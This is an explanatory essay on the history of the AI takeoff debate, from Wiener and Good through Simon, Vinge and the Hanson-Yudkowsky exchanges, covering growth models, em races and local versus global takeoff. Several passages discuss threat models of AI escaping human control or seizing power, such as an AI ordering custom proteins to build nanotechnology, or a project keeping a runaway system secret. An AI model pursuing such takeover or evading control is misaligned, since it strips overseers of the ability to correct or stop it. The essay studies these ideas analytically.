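# Economic and engineering views of AI takeoff and control: what each expected and what has held up

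## The terms, the people and the debate before 2008

The debate over AI takeoff is about how quickly machines will improve once they can do roughly what people can do, and whether one project or a whole economy of projects will do the improving. Some writers reasoned as economists and expected machine intelligence to come through many firms, trade and a long run of small improvements. Others reasoned as designers of a single machine and expected one system to improve itself and surpass everyone else, so it would have to be made safe first. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at greatest length, between 2008 and 2013, but both ways of thinking go back another half century.

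*Takeoff* is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. It is *local* if the growth stays within one project and *global* if a whole economy of projects shares it. Speed and locality are separate questions, since a world economy could double every month with nobody in charge of it, and one laboratory could pull away from the rest over twenty years. *Foom* means a takeoff that is both fast (weeks or less) and local. The local/global wording came up in November 2008, in a dispute over a title. Hanson had listed the things that let one competitor finish far ahead of the others under the title "Friendliness Factors". Yudkowsky objected that by "Friendly" he meant a system's final values and behaviour, however large its lead, and that "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been clearer. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

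*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the work that makes the next AI better. This may go on for years without dramatic change if each gain makes the next one harder to find. If progress instead keeps accelerating for a long stretch, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. *Diffusion* is the adoption of an existing ability by firms, households and governments, which can take far longer than inventing it. *Control* is the ability of people to direct, correct or stop AI systems, whether by design or through institutions such as courts and markets.

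### Wiener and Good

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out the problem of control in a lecture in December 1959. In the printed version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the view that a machine can produce only what somebody put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that, after ten to twenty hours of play and training, could beat the man who had programmed it.

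Wiener's argument is mostly about time. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but they may understand it long after it has finished the job. Correcting a machine also requires information, not only power. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. An off switch is little help to an operator who does not know when to press it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that a nation trains for nuclear war on war games with badly chosen scoring may win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener therefore demanded that, with machines too fast to interrupt, people make sure "the purpose put into the machine is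 the purpose which we really desire".

This is already the engineering framing, with one machine, one operator and one goal that the operator may have specified badly. Competitors and prices hardly figure in it, though Wiener had written about economic competition before. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) quotes his earlier warning that automatic machines were the economic equivalent of slave labour, and that people who competed with them would have to accept a slave's terms. He expected unemployment to make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". In 1960 he used the slavery comparison again, this time to argue that an owner who wants a slave to be both clever and obedient cannot fully have both.

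I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the idea of runaway improvement. He had most of it by 1959, when he said in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would no longer need to work. Good said that whether this ended in utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

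The famous version is Good's 1965 paper on the first ultraintelligent machine, whose key paragraph is reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The first steps follow from the definition, but an explosion also requires each better machine to find the next improvement easily enough to keep the process going. Good gave no rate of improvement. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

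Two of Good's remarks deserve more attention, one about cost and one about control. A British computer expert had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought that about double the money might buy ultraintelligence. On that reckoning, nobody would pay to stop at human-level AI. The second remark is a condition on his claim that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We...* points out that people who quote the paragraph tend to drop this condition, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which Good made human survival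 depend on building the machine early. The condition is also odd, because it has people relying on the machine for instructions on how to control it.

### Simon, radical and conservative

Herbert Simon expected machines at least as capable as those Good expected, and at least as soon, but he drew almost none of the same conclusions about their consequences. His doctorate was in political science, but he did much of his work among economists and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. He also wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes a speech in which they announced that machines able to think, learn and create already existed, and that in "a visible future" these machines would handle every problem open to the human mind. Simon also said that machines would be able within twenty years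 to do "any work a man can do", a line that The American Interest dates to 1956. According to a hostile review by Gray (1970) in a student newspaper, Simon's *The Shape of Automation* (1965) predicted that in less than twenty-five years technology would replace people in every function they perform in organisations.

Simon called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. In The New York Review of Books in November 1965, the sociologist Daniel Bell explained the economic conservatism through the principle of comparative advantage. Employers choose between people and machines by relative cost, so people move towards the work where the machines' lead is smallest. In Simon's example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. The share of bookkeepers in the workforce then falls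 and the share of stenographers rises, even though computers are faster at both tasks. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes a 1960 essay in which Simon listed the human abilities he expected machines to be slowest to replace: the brain as a flexible general problem-solver, the flexible use of hands and senses, and legs that can carry all this over rough ground.

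The first chapter of the book also contains a small model of wages, which Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) works through. The economy makes one good, which people either consume or save as capital. Each unit of output takes *a* units of labour and *b* units of capital. With a wage *w* and an interest rate *r*, a technique in use just breaks even:

*w·a* + (1 + *r*)·*b* = 1

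If an invention lowers *a* or *b* and the interest rate stays the same, the wage rises because the whole gain goes to labour, even when the invention was meant to save labour. For example, if *r* is 10% and *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the wage is 0.9. Cutting the labour requirement, *a*, to 0.4 raises the wage to 1.125, while cutting the capital requirement, *b*, to 0.4 instead raises it to 1.12. Simon saw one way for technology to push wages down. An invention might need more capital but save enough labour to be worth adopting, and if enough firms adopted it, capital would grow scarce and the interest rate would rise sharply. If *a* fell to 0.45, *b* rose to 0.52 and the interest rate rose to 25%, the wage would drop to about 0.78.

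The result therefore depends heavily on the interest rate. The economist Ben Moll, commenting under Digitopoly's post, wrote that he and two colleagues could overturn it by assuming that savers do not supply unlimited capital at a constant rate. The model also assumes that every technique needs some labour, a limitation that matters more for AI. If *a* is zero, the equation no longer determines a wage. Simon used this model even though he was predicting machines that could do any human work.

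Simon himself raised the awkward precedent of horses, whose number fell from 21 million in 1915 to 2 million by 1960, according to figures Gray takes from the book, because a horse "could no longer produce enough to pay its keep". According to Digitopoly, Simon answered that the supply of people, unlike that of horses, does not depend on the market for them. This explains why people would not disappear as the horses did, but not whether their wages would cover their living costs. On wages, he relied on the model. He proposed that the society that gained from a change should generously compensate those who lost out. Gray, thinking of the former coal miners of Appalachia, did not believe it would.

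The evidence of the time favoured Simon. Bell cited a government survey of 1,325,000 federal employees whose agencies had brought in data-processing machines. Over three years the machines displaced 1,600 of them, and 2% of those, about 30 people, lost their jobs. In May 1966 Simon wrote to the same magazine that unemployment was below 4% after fifty years of rapid technical change, and that economic institutions, rather than technology, set its level. But these machines did only a small part of what people do. Langlois judged in 2002 that Simon's 1960 forecasts about the division of work had held up remarkably well, but that judgement is limited in the same way, because nobody had yet built the machine that Simon expected as a technologist.

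The incomes that Simon projected in that letter are more revealing than the jobs figures. He put the average at $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046. Incomes would thus double every twenty years, growing about 3.5% a year, for sixty years after the date by which he expected machines to match people at everything. This steady growth is nothing like the explosion Good described. Simon and Good agreed on what machines would be able to do, and roughly when, but they differed completely about the world that would result, and neither seems to have tried to settle the disagreement with the other.

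### Vinge and the exchange of 1998

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, gave Good's idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that progress would speed up greatly once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and that the new minds would create still better ones on ever shorter time scales. He drew an analogy with evolution, in which natural selection can test an adaptation only by letting animals live and die, whereas people can try things out in their heads. Vinge expected superhuman minds to improve on people by a similar margin. He thought Good had understood the runaway improvement but missed its most disturbing consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

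This argument depends on Good's idea of a machine that designs better machines, but Vinge's reason for thinking that nobody could stop it was broadly economic. He expected competition to lead somebody to build such a machine, though he thought people could still set the initial conditions.

Hanson found that conversations about the idea wandered too much to test it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to send comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hanson's page for the exchange, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), lists the invitees, including Good, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian.

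The philosopher Max More, a leading figure among the Extropians, made the fullest economic objection. He doubted that human-level AI would turn into superintelligence automatically or at once. Even if it did, the new minds would have to work through an economy of slower people, firms and habits, which he expected to slow them down. He predicted a surge of progress rather than a singularity. Another commenter made much the same point in terms of physics, arguing that any runaway process meets resistance and that most of humanity would take no part in this one.

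Hanson questioned Vinge's claims about the rate of progress. In *Clarifying Timing Claims*, posted on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that future minds might think in ways radically different from ours and asked what this implied about speed. He read Vinge as claiming that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved. That claim can be checked, at least roughly, against the growth of world output, and Hanson thought the comparison raised problems for it. Even if the claim held, Vinge's timing would not follow without knowing how steeply progress rises with processor speed. That June, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had already treated explosive growth as a question of investment and its returns. A message on the list headed *Re: Singularity: been there, done that* went further in putting the idea in economic terms. It described a "smarter"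 creature as one whose labour commands a high price, and the singularity as a period of very high growth in which investment in better computer labour pays enormous dividends.

On 11 September Yudkowsky (1998), who turned nineteen that month, told Hanson that Vinge's paradigm was correct but too abstract to debate until somebody fleshed it out with a specific model and assumptions that others could challenge. His own model was a "seed AI", a program built to redesign itself. Hanson answered that he had asked about *Vinge's* concept so that everybody would be criticising the same thing. Yudkowsky replied that he was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity". Ten years later they still disagreed in much the same way, with Hanson asking for claims he could check against the historical record and Yudkowsky asking how the machine would work.

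Vinge did not settle the question of speed. In a message that Finney (1998) quotes, Hanson complained that he and More had both disputed the timing and that Vinge had only referred More to his answer to someone else. On 16 September Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points, neither of which included a growth rate: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances.

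### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson came to economics late, after studying physics and the philosophy of science and spending most of a decade in AI and statistics research at Lockheed and NASA. He then took a doctorate in social science at Caltech. In the summer of 1998 he was signing his messages as a health policy scholar at Berkeley, and the next year he joined the economics department at George Mason University. Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no degree. He was writing about the singularity by 1996, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, initially to build a self-improving AI. He came to think that building one without first solving the problem of its goals could be fatal. By the time of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, the institute described its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an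 intelligence explosion. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013.

After the mailing lists, the argument moved to Overcoming Bias, a blog on rationality that Hanson started in 2006 and on which Yudkowsky wrote almost daily for long stretches. The two men held their main debate there in late 2008 in alternating posts, with guest contributions from the economist James Miller and from Carl Shulman, later a researcher at MIRI. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, according to LessWrong, the community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts. In 2013 MIRI collected the posts, together with a transcript of the live debate and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. Most of this was quick blogging, and the two men's positions are sometimes easier to find in the comments than in the posts.

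"Economic" and "engineering" are labels for ways of reasoning, and they don't describe the people well. Simon belongs under both. Yudkowsky is not an engineer, while Hanson worked as an AI researcher before he worked as an economist. In his 2013 report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky treats Good's explosion as a question about the returns on reinvested thinking.

Hanson did not speak for his profession, and most academic economists took no part in the debate. He had invited De Long and Varian to take part in 1998, but neither appears among the commenters in the 2013 reprint, *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*, by Brin, Broderick and colleagues. Miller, who took part in 2008, was an exception. Economists who had never heard of the debate might well have rejected parts of the case that Hanson made using economic methods.

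## The economic case: growth spread across many firms and machines

Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the world economy grow far faster than it ever has, but he doubted that a single machine or project would produce that growth. In a November 2008 list of agreements and disagreements, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he put the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%. He thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. He thought they agreed on most other points, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century.

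### Growth modes

Hanson based his expectation of speed on economic history. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), he announced that world growth looked like a sequence of steady exponential periods, and that the next one might bring a doubling time of between one month and four years. His full argument is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, that paper was the first study of economic output, rather than population, over such a long span.

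Nobody recorded output in 5000 BC, so Hanson relied on a series that Brad De Long had built from population estimates. People lived near subsistence for most of history, which means that total output rose and fell roughly with their number. Hanson swapped in newer population figures for the earliest dates and fitted exponential curves to the resulting 54 data points, which run from two million BC to 2000. Each curve is a growth mode, a long period in which output doubles at a roughly steady interval. For comparison he added the growth of animal brains before humans. In the version he preferred, the modes look like this:

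| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The last doubling time looks wrong, since the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. His explanation was that the industrial transition had not finished. In the formula that joins the curves, an exponent for each transition sets how abruptly one mode gives way to the next. Farming replaced hunting abruptly, presumably because the two competed for land and labour. Industry and farming helped each other grow, so that transition has been slow. In the fitted model, the industrial part of the economy overtakes the older part only in 2020.

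Hanson assumed that the next mode would exceed industry by about as much as earlier modes exceeded their predecessors. Dividing 6.3 years by the three past speed-ups gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum, uses rounder numbers, with an economy that doubles every 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 and 250 times. Fifteen years is about 780 weeks, so the next doubling time would be 3 to 13 weeks. The article gives "a week to a month", which fits the 6.3-year figure better than the 15-year one. Hanson thought that if the change came on as gradually as industry did, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and two years later it might have grown a million-fold.

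He was much less sure about the date. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming. By 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so by that pattern the next transition would be overdue. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition comes around 2075.

Hanson's simplest explanation for why a faster growth mode didn't start sooner was that it needs an economy of a certain size or density. Many activities grow faster than the economy for a while, then slow down because the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one of them reorganises everything else. Hanson suspected that the activity behind industrial growth was the network of specialists who exchange scientific and technical knowledge, partly because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. If so, the most recent acceleration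 came from people getting better at sharing what they knew, an improvement no single firm could have kept to itself.

All this rests on two transitions in output, or three if brain size counts. Hanson conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He also refitted his models using only data up to 1900. Output actually rose 37-fold over the twentieth century. A simple sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise, but the version he preferred forecast only 22-fold. At the 2020 crossover, the preferred model puts output growth at about 5.5% a year, the average of the old and new rates, but actual world growth around then was nearer 3%. Hanson had warned that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates.

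In a rival reading of the same history, growth speeds up continuously. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* writes this as *g* = *s* · *y*^*B*, where *y* is the level of output or population, *g* is its growth rate and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, but if *B* is one, the growth rate rises in proportion to the level and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population in 1960, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Hanson fitted one to output, and it reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10%, compared with under 2% for his growth modes. Holden Karnofsky, in *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, treats the question as open, since either continuous acceleration or a new mode could explain why growth is so much faster in the modern era.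 The choice has limited bearing on the dispute with Yudkowsky, because both curves describe the growth of the whole world economy.

### Machines as workers

To find an invention that could cause another jump, Hanson asked what the economy spends its money on. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small share of a rich economy. Manufacturing is less than a tenth of American output, so even radical nanotechnology would lower costs in only a small part of the economy. But wages take about two thirds of all income, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything.

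He had already worked out the consequences in 1998. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a textbook model of production:

*Y* = *A* · *L*^α · *K*^β · *M*^γ

Here *Y* is output, *A* the general level of technology, *L* labour, *M* ordinary computers and *K* all other capital. The exponents set how much each input matters. Hanson extended the model by defining labour as the sum of human workers, *H*, and machines able to do the same work, *U*.

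While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers make human work more productive, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Once computer prices fall far enough, investors start buying machine workers and keep buying them until they earn the same return as ordinary computers. From then on, human workers compete with machines that keep getting cheaper, so if computer prices halve every two years, wages do too.

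Growth changes at the same point. Let *t* be the growth rate of general technology, *h* that of the human population and *p* the rate at which computer prices fall. Steady growth is then:

before: (*t* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

after: (*t* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing 1% a year, population growing 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years (a *p* of about 35%). The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles output every 16 years. The second gives 45%, which doubles it every 18 months. Labour, which grows only as fast as the human population in the first formula, grows as fast as firms can afford to build it in the second. The second formula's denominator is smaller because the economy can produce its own workers, who then produce more.

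The results are sensitive to what people can still do that machines can't. If customers insist on a human being for some services, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months and human wages rise again. The results are even more sensitive to how technology improves. Hanson tried a version in which it improves with experience of production. Shifting just 0.009 of labour's 0.25 exponent from people to machines then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and with a shift of 0.01 the growth rate kept climbing. He set that version aside to keep his estimates conservative. An economist's model can therefore produce something very like Good's explosion, but across the whole economy.

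Yudkowsky complained that the workers in such models are black boxes, much like people but cheaper to make, and that nobody redesigns them to build a bigger or better mind. Hanson saw this as a strength because the forecast needs only machines that do most mental work as well as people do, whether or not they keep getting smarter. That seems right about growth. But the model assumes competitive markets from the start, with investors free to buy any kind of machine, so it can't be evidence that no project would pull ahead.

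The paper also has a more realistic version, in which machines take over one kind of job at a time. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson compared this to water rising over a landscape of tasks. The tasks where people have the greatest advantage are on the high ground, and the water covers those that machines do better. As it rises, people lose the flooded tasks, but the remaining work becomes more valuable. Cars, for example, lowered the incomes of saddle makers and stable hands but raised the pay of machinists and designers. Wages are in danger if the water reaches a wide plateau, where a small further rise floods a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson expected such a plateau if the first capable machines were copies of human brains, since these would be about as good as people at almost everything.

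If machines can do every job, most people cannot live on their wages. Hanson thought they could live comfortably on what they own, since land and businesses would gain value about as fast as the economy grew. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reports a conversation with him in *What the Future Holds*, agreed that human consumption would stay well above subsistence, while far more numerous machines earned only enough to cover their upkeep. This depends on people owning property to begin with and being able to keep it, and Hanson relied on law to protect their ownership.

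### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson could not base his case against a runaway project on growth models, and he opened the 2008 debate with a thought experiment. UberTool is an imaginary company whose tools are each useful for improving the others. It plans to spend millions on rounds of mutual improvement, keep the main gains to itself, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He pointed out that tools have always helped to improve other tools, and that bursts of such improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

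Yudkowsky replied that the company would need an innovation comparable to animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and that farming was too low a standard. If an innovation looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason to expect its effect to be smaller than farming's. He added that he would distrust founders who talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in such a tool would not act that way.

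The next day Hanson gave a real example. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. He led a skilled team in this work for years, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Hanson thought that if any group could have pulled ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, it was this one, because it had understood the most powerful invention of the century well before most people did. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically better at making tools. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if it could have seen modern software, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which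 usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky wrote later that month that his first reaction was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" After reading some of Engelbart's 1962 paper, he took the comparison more seriously and tried to explain the failure. Suppose Engelbart thought better software would make a writer 20% more productive. If only a tenth of the effort he hoped to save goes into dealing with the typewriter, and the rest goes into having ideas, the gain is 2%. The software doesn't improve the part of the brain that has the ideas, which would have to improve for the next round of tools to come faster.

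In a second calculation, a small firm gains little overall from making its own researchers more productive, because it gets nearly all of its technology from outside. If it produces 1% of the progress it uses, making its researchers 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile in which each neutron releases less than one further neutron on average, so the reaction dies out. He granted that Engelbart could not have taken over the world even if he had tried. Computer mice did spread widely, but slowly and as part of ordinary economic growth.

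Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore both thought Engelbart's failure was predictable, but they drew different lessons from it. Yudkowsky's explanation allows an exception for a tool that is itself a mind. Such a tool could take over more and more of the work done by engineers outside the project, so the project would no longer have to wait for them. This answers Hanson's question of why anyone should believe in a self-improving AI but not in UberTool. It doesn't show that anyone can build such a mind within one project.

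Hanson explained his view of improvement most clearly in a 2010 post comparing minds to cities. Land in and around New York, an area equal to a square fifty-two miles on a side, was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how the city is organised. Much of that organisation dates from the age of horses and typewriters, and no one understands at a deep level why it works. Somebody who discovered a powerful theory of cities could therefore design a better one, make trillions from the land, and spend the money on still better designs. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well by getting many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. The comparison is limited because programmers can copy a program and test thousands of variants overnight, which nobody can do with New York.

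### What decides the size of a lead

Hanson wrote his "Friendliness Factors" with ordinary products in mind, such as lawnmowers and mobile phones. Leads grow when competitors start with unequal resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when the first to arrive can seize something valuable and defend it easily. They also grow when competitors work for a long time before anyone compares results, or when design is *lumpy*, meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices. Whoever gets those choices right is far ahead, whereas luck tends to average out over thousands of small ones.

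Other conditions also keep competitors close together. A firm that buys parts from its rivals shares its gains with them. Information leaks let rivals copy what works, and shared standards make leaks more useful because competitors with similar designs can apply what they learn. Firms that own shares in one another have less to lose if a rival wins, and antitrust law can stop a winner from taking too much. Having more competitors narrows the gap between first and second place but widens the gap between the leader and the average competitor.

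Hanson then applied the list to the great transitions. The ancestors of present life seem to have eliminated every trace of any other kind of life, and humans left chimpanzees far behind. The first farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to how easily innovations leaked to others. Chimpanzees cannot copy human inventions, but neighbouring tribes could learn to farm, and other countries could learn from Britain. He expected AI developers to be able to learn from one another in a similar way.

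Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was how much the competitors' designs differ, because knowledge leaked from a very different system is hard to use. Another was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round of work. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. The list did not settle their disagreement, but it divided it into smaller ones that could be checked.

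### Content, Cyc and ems

The most important factor was lumpy design. As he began to wrap up the debate in December 2008, Hanson divided an AI system into its *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, and its *content*, the many small modular pieces. If systems improve mostly by gaining content, and most developers follow common standards, then developers can use each other's improvements and the whole industry may grow very fast together. A runaway project would need a long series of deep architectural insights that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, but Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over the world.

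This explains Hanson's respect for Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had spent more than twenty years entering common-sense knowledge into a computer, mostly by hand. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could modify some of its own rules for discovery, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people would have to supply knowledge until a system had enough to read and ask questions. Hanson thought that anyone who admired Eurisko should take this lesson seriously.

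Yudkowsky thought almost everything in Cyc was fake knowledge. As a test, he suggested replacing all the English names in an AI with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, would play as well as before, while Cyc would have little left beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson called this a bad test because the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. He also said that "content" included anything that helps a system direct its attention well, such as the expectations about the world that a baby is born with, as well as facts like the capital of France. Their views were therefore closer than the quarrel over Cyc suggests, although Yudkowsky believed that a good architecture could learn most of this content without much help.

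Even so, Hanson thought the most likely route to human-level AI was to copy the brain without understanding it, and he expected this to succeed before hand-built AI did. An *em*, short for whole-brain emulation, is a particular human brain scanned in fine detail and run as software. Making one would require good enough scanners, cheap enough computers, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns inputs into outputs. In 2008 he guessed that this would take two to six decades.

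Hanson described the race to build ems in business terms. When an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most run out of money within a decade. Eventually one of them produces a sane and cooperative em that costs far too much to be useful, and the news brings enormous investment into the field. Hanson couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The groups then race to cut costs, with large savings at first and smaller ones later. Sales start when an em costs less than the professional it replaces, but buyers and regulators take months or years to adjust. The winners might make trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

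Carl Shulman thought this underrated what copying makes possible. The leading project could choose a few loyal experts, scan them, and run millions of copies with the same aims. Hanson had assumed that no powerful cartel would exist, but in Shulman's view these copies would immediately form one. Shulman also doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the project in private hands. Hanson replied that firms seeking profit would choose people for their earning power rather than their loyalty, and that copies were unlikely to stay united, since even twins fight. His reply answers the case of a commercial project better than that of a government one. On the government case, he offered mainly the hope that an "economically powerful Stalin" would not return.

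Hanson expected engineers to make ems (brain emulations) several orders of magnitude cheaper to run without really understanding them. Yudkowsky objected that anyone who could do that without driving the ems insane could also make them smarter, and the ems would then no longer be black boxes.

### Caplan, and Hanson's later statements

In Econlib's *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, Caplan agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, but he was surprised that Hanson, like his opponent in the debate, found it plausible at all. He argued that clever adults do not get steadily cleverer, even when they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world. The first argument is weak when applied to machines, because people cannot edit and rerun their own brains the way a program could edit and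 rerun its own code. The second is probably true, but it does not show how far above human ability the levelling off begins.

Hanson restated his position in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016). By then deep learning had made rapid progress, and the foundation's staff thought a few more advances of that size might be enough for human-level AI. Hanson disagreed because he thought the brain has many modules with different structures, and a single mental task may use several of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving one. He compared this to Google, whose software gave it a large advantage in its own industry but only a small one relative to the world economy. He also argued that a project that still needs to trade with others will find it hard to keep a decisive lead. He did not rule out a massive rise in growth rates in the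 near future, and he thought a large community of AIs that shared what they learned might advance very quickly, much as human culture did.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson framed the question as how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in large jumps. He cited the best locomotives since about 1800, where the largest jumps are a small part of the total improvement, and academic citations, where the most cited papers receive a fairly small fraction of the total. He agreed that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human Go players, was a lump, but thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. Evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would have shifted his view.

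In the same interview, Hanson said that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He said he would be very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience of AI who thought the field was almost there. Seven years later, that timing looks badly wrong. His claim about locality could still be right, because many firms could reach human-level AI at about the same time even if it arrives much sooner than he expected.

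## The engineering case: one system that improves itself

Yudkowsky thought that none of Hanson's examples, from farming to Engelbart's mouse, had changed the human brain. His own argument was about a program that could rewrite the parts of itself that do the thinking.

Yudkowsky defined his claim on 1 December 2008, in a post that he and Hanson later reprinted. He wrote that at some point in the development of AI, capability would probably increase fast and locally, or "AI go FOOM". By "fast" he meant "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". By "FOOM" he meant that the AI becomes "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and can quickly deliver technology that would take people decades. He thought this would probably include full molecular nanotechnology, which builds machines molecule by molecule. The AI might achieve it by ordering custom proteins over the internet.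 An AI as intelligent as Einstein but unable to act on the world would not count.

Ten days later Yudkowsky relaxed the timing, writing that his argument would still hold if the foom took two years. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he thought people pay too much attention to the difference because both are human lengths of time. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. He evidently cared more about one project being far ahead than about exactly how long the foom would take.

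### Optimisers that could not rewrite themselves

The argument starts from a definition of intelligence that applies to more than minds. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a post from June 2008, Yudkowsky described the power of a mind as its ability to hit small targets in a large search space. For a planner the space is possible futures, and for an inventor it is possible designs. Car parts put together at random would almost certainly not make something that moves, so a process that reliably produces cars is hitting a very small target. Yudkowsky called this ability *optimisation power*, and natural selection has it too, even though it doesn't think.

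Natural selection is a simple procedure in which genes mutate, organisms reproduce and some leave more offspring than others. It produced cats, which are far more complicated than the procedure, but cats do nothing to improve it. Changes to the procedure itself have been rare. Yudkowsky listed cells, DNA and sex, the last of which let selection recombine genes from different parents. Biologists organise the history of life around such changes, but Yudkowsky thought a good programmer would come up with ideas of this kind in the first ten minutes.

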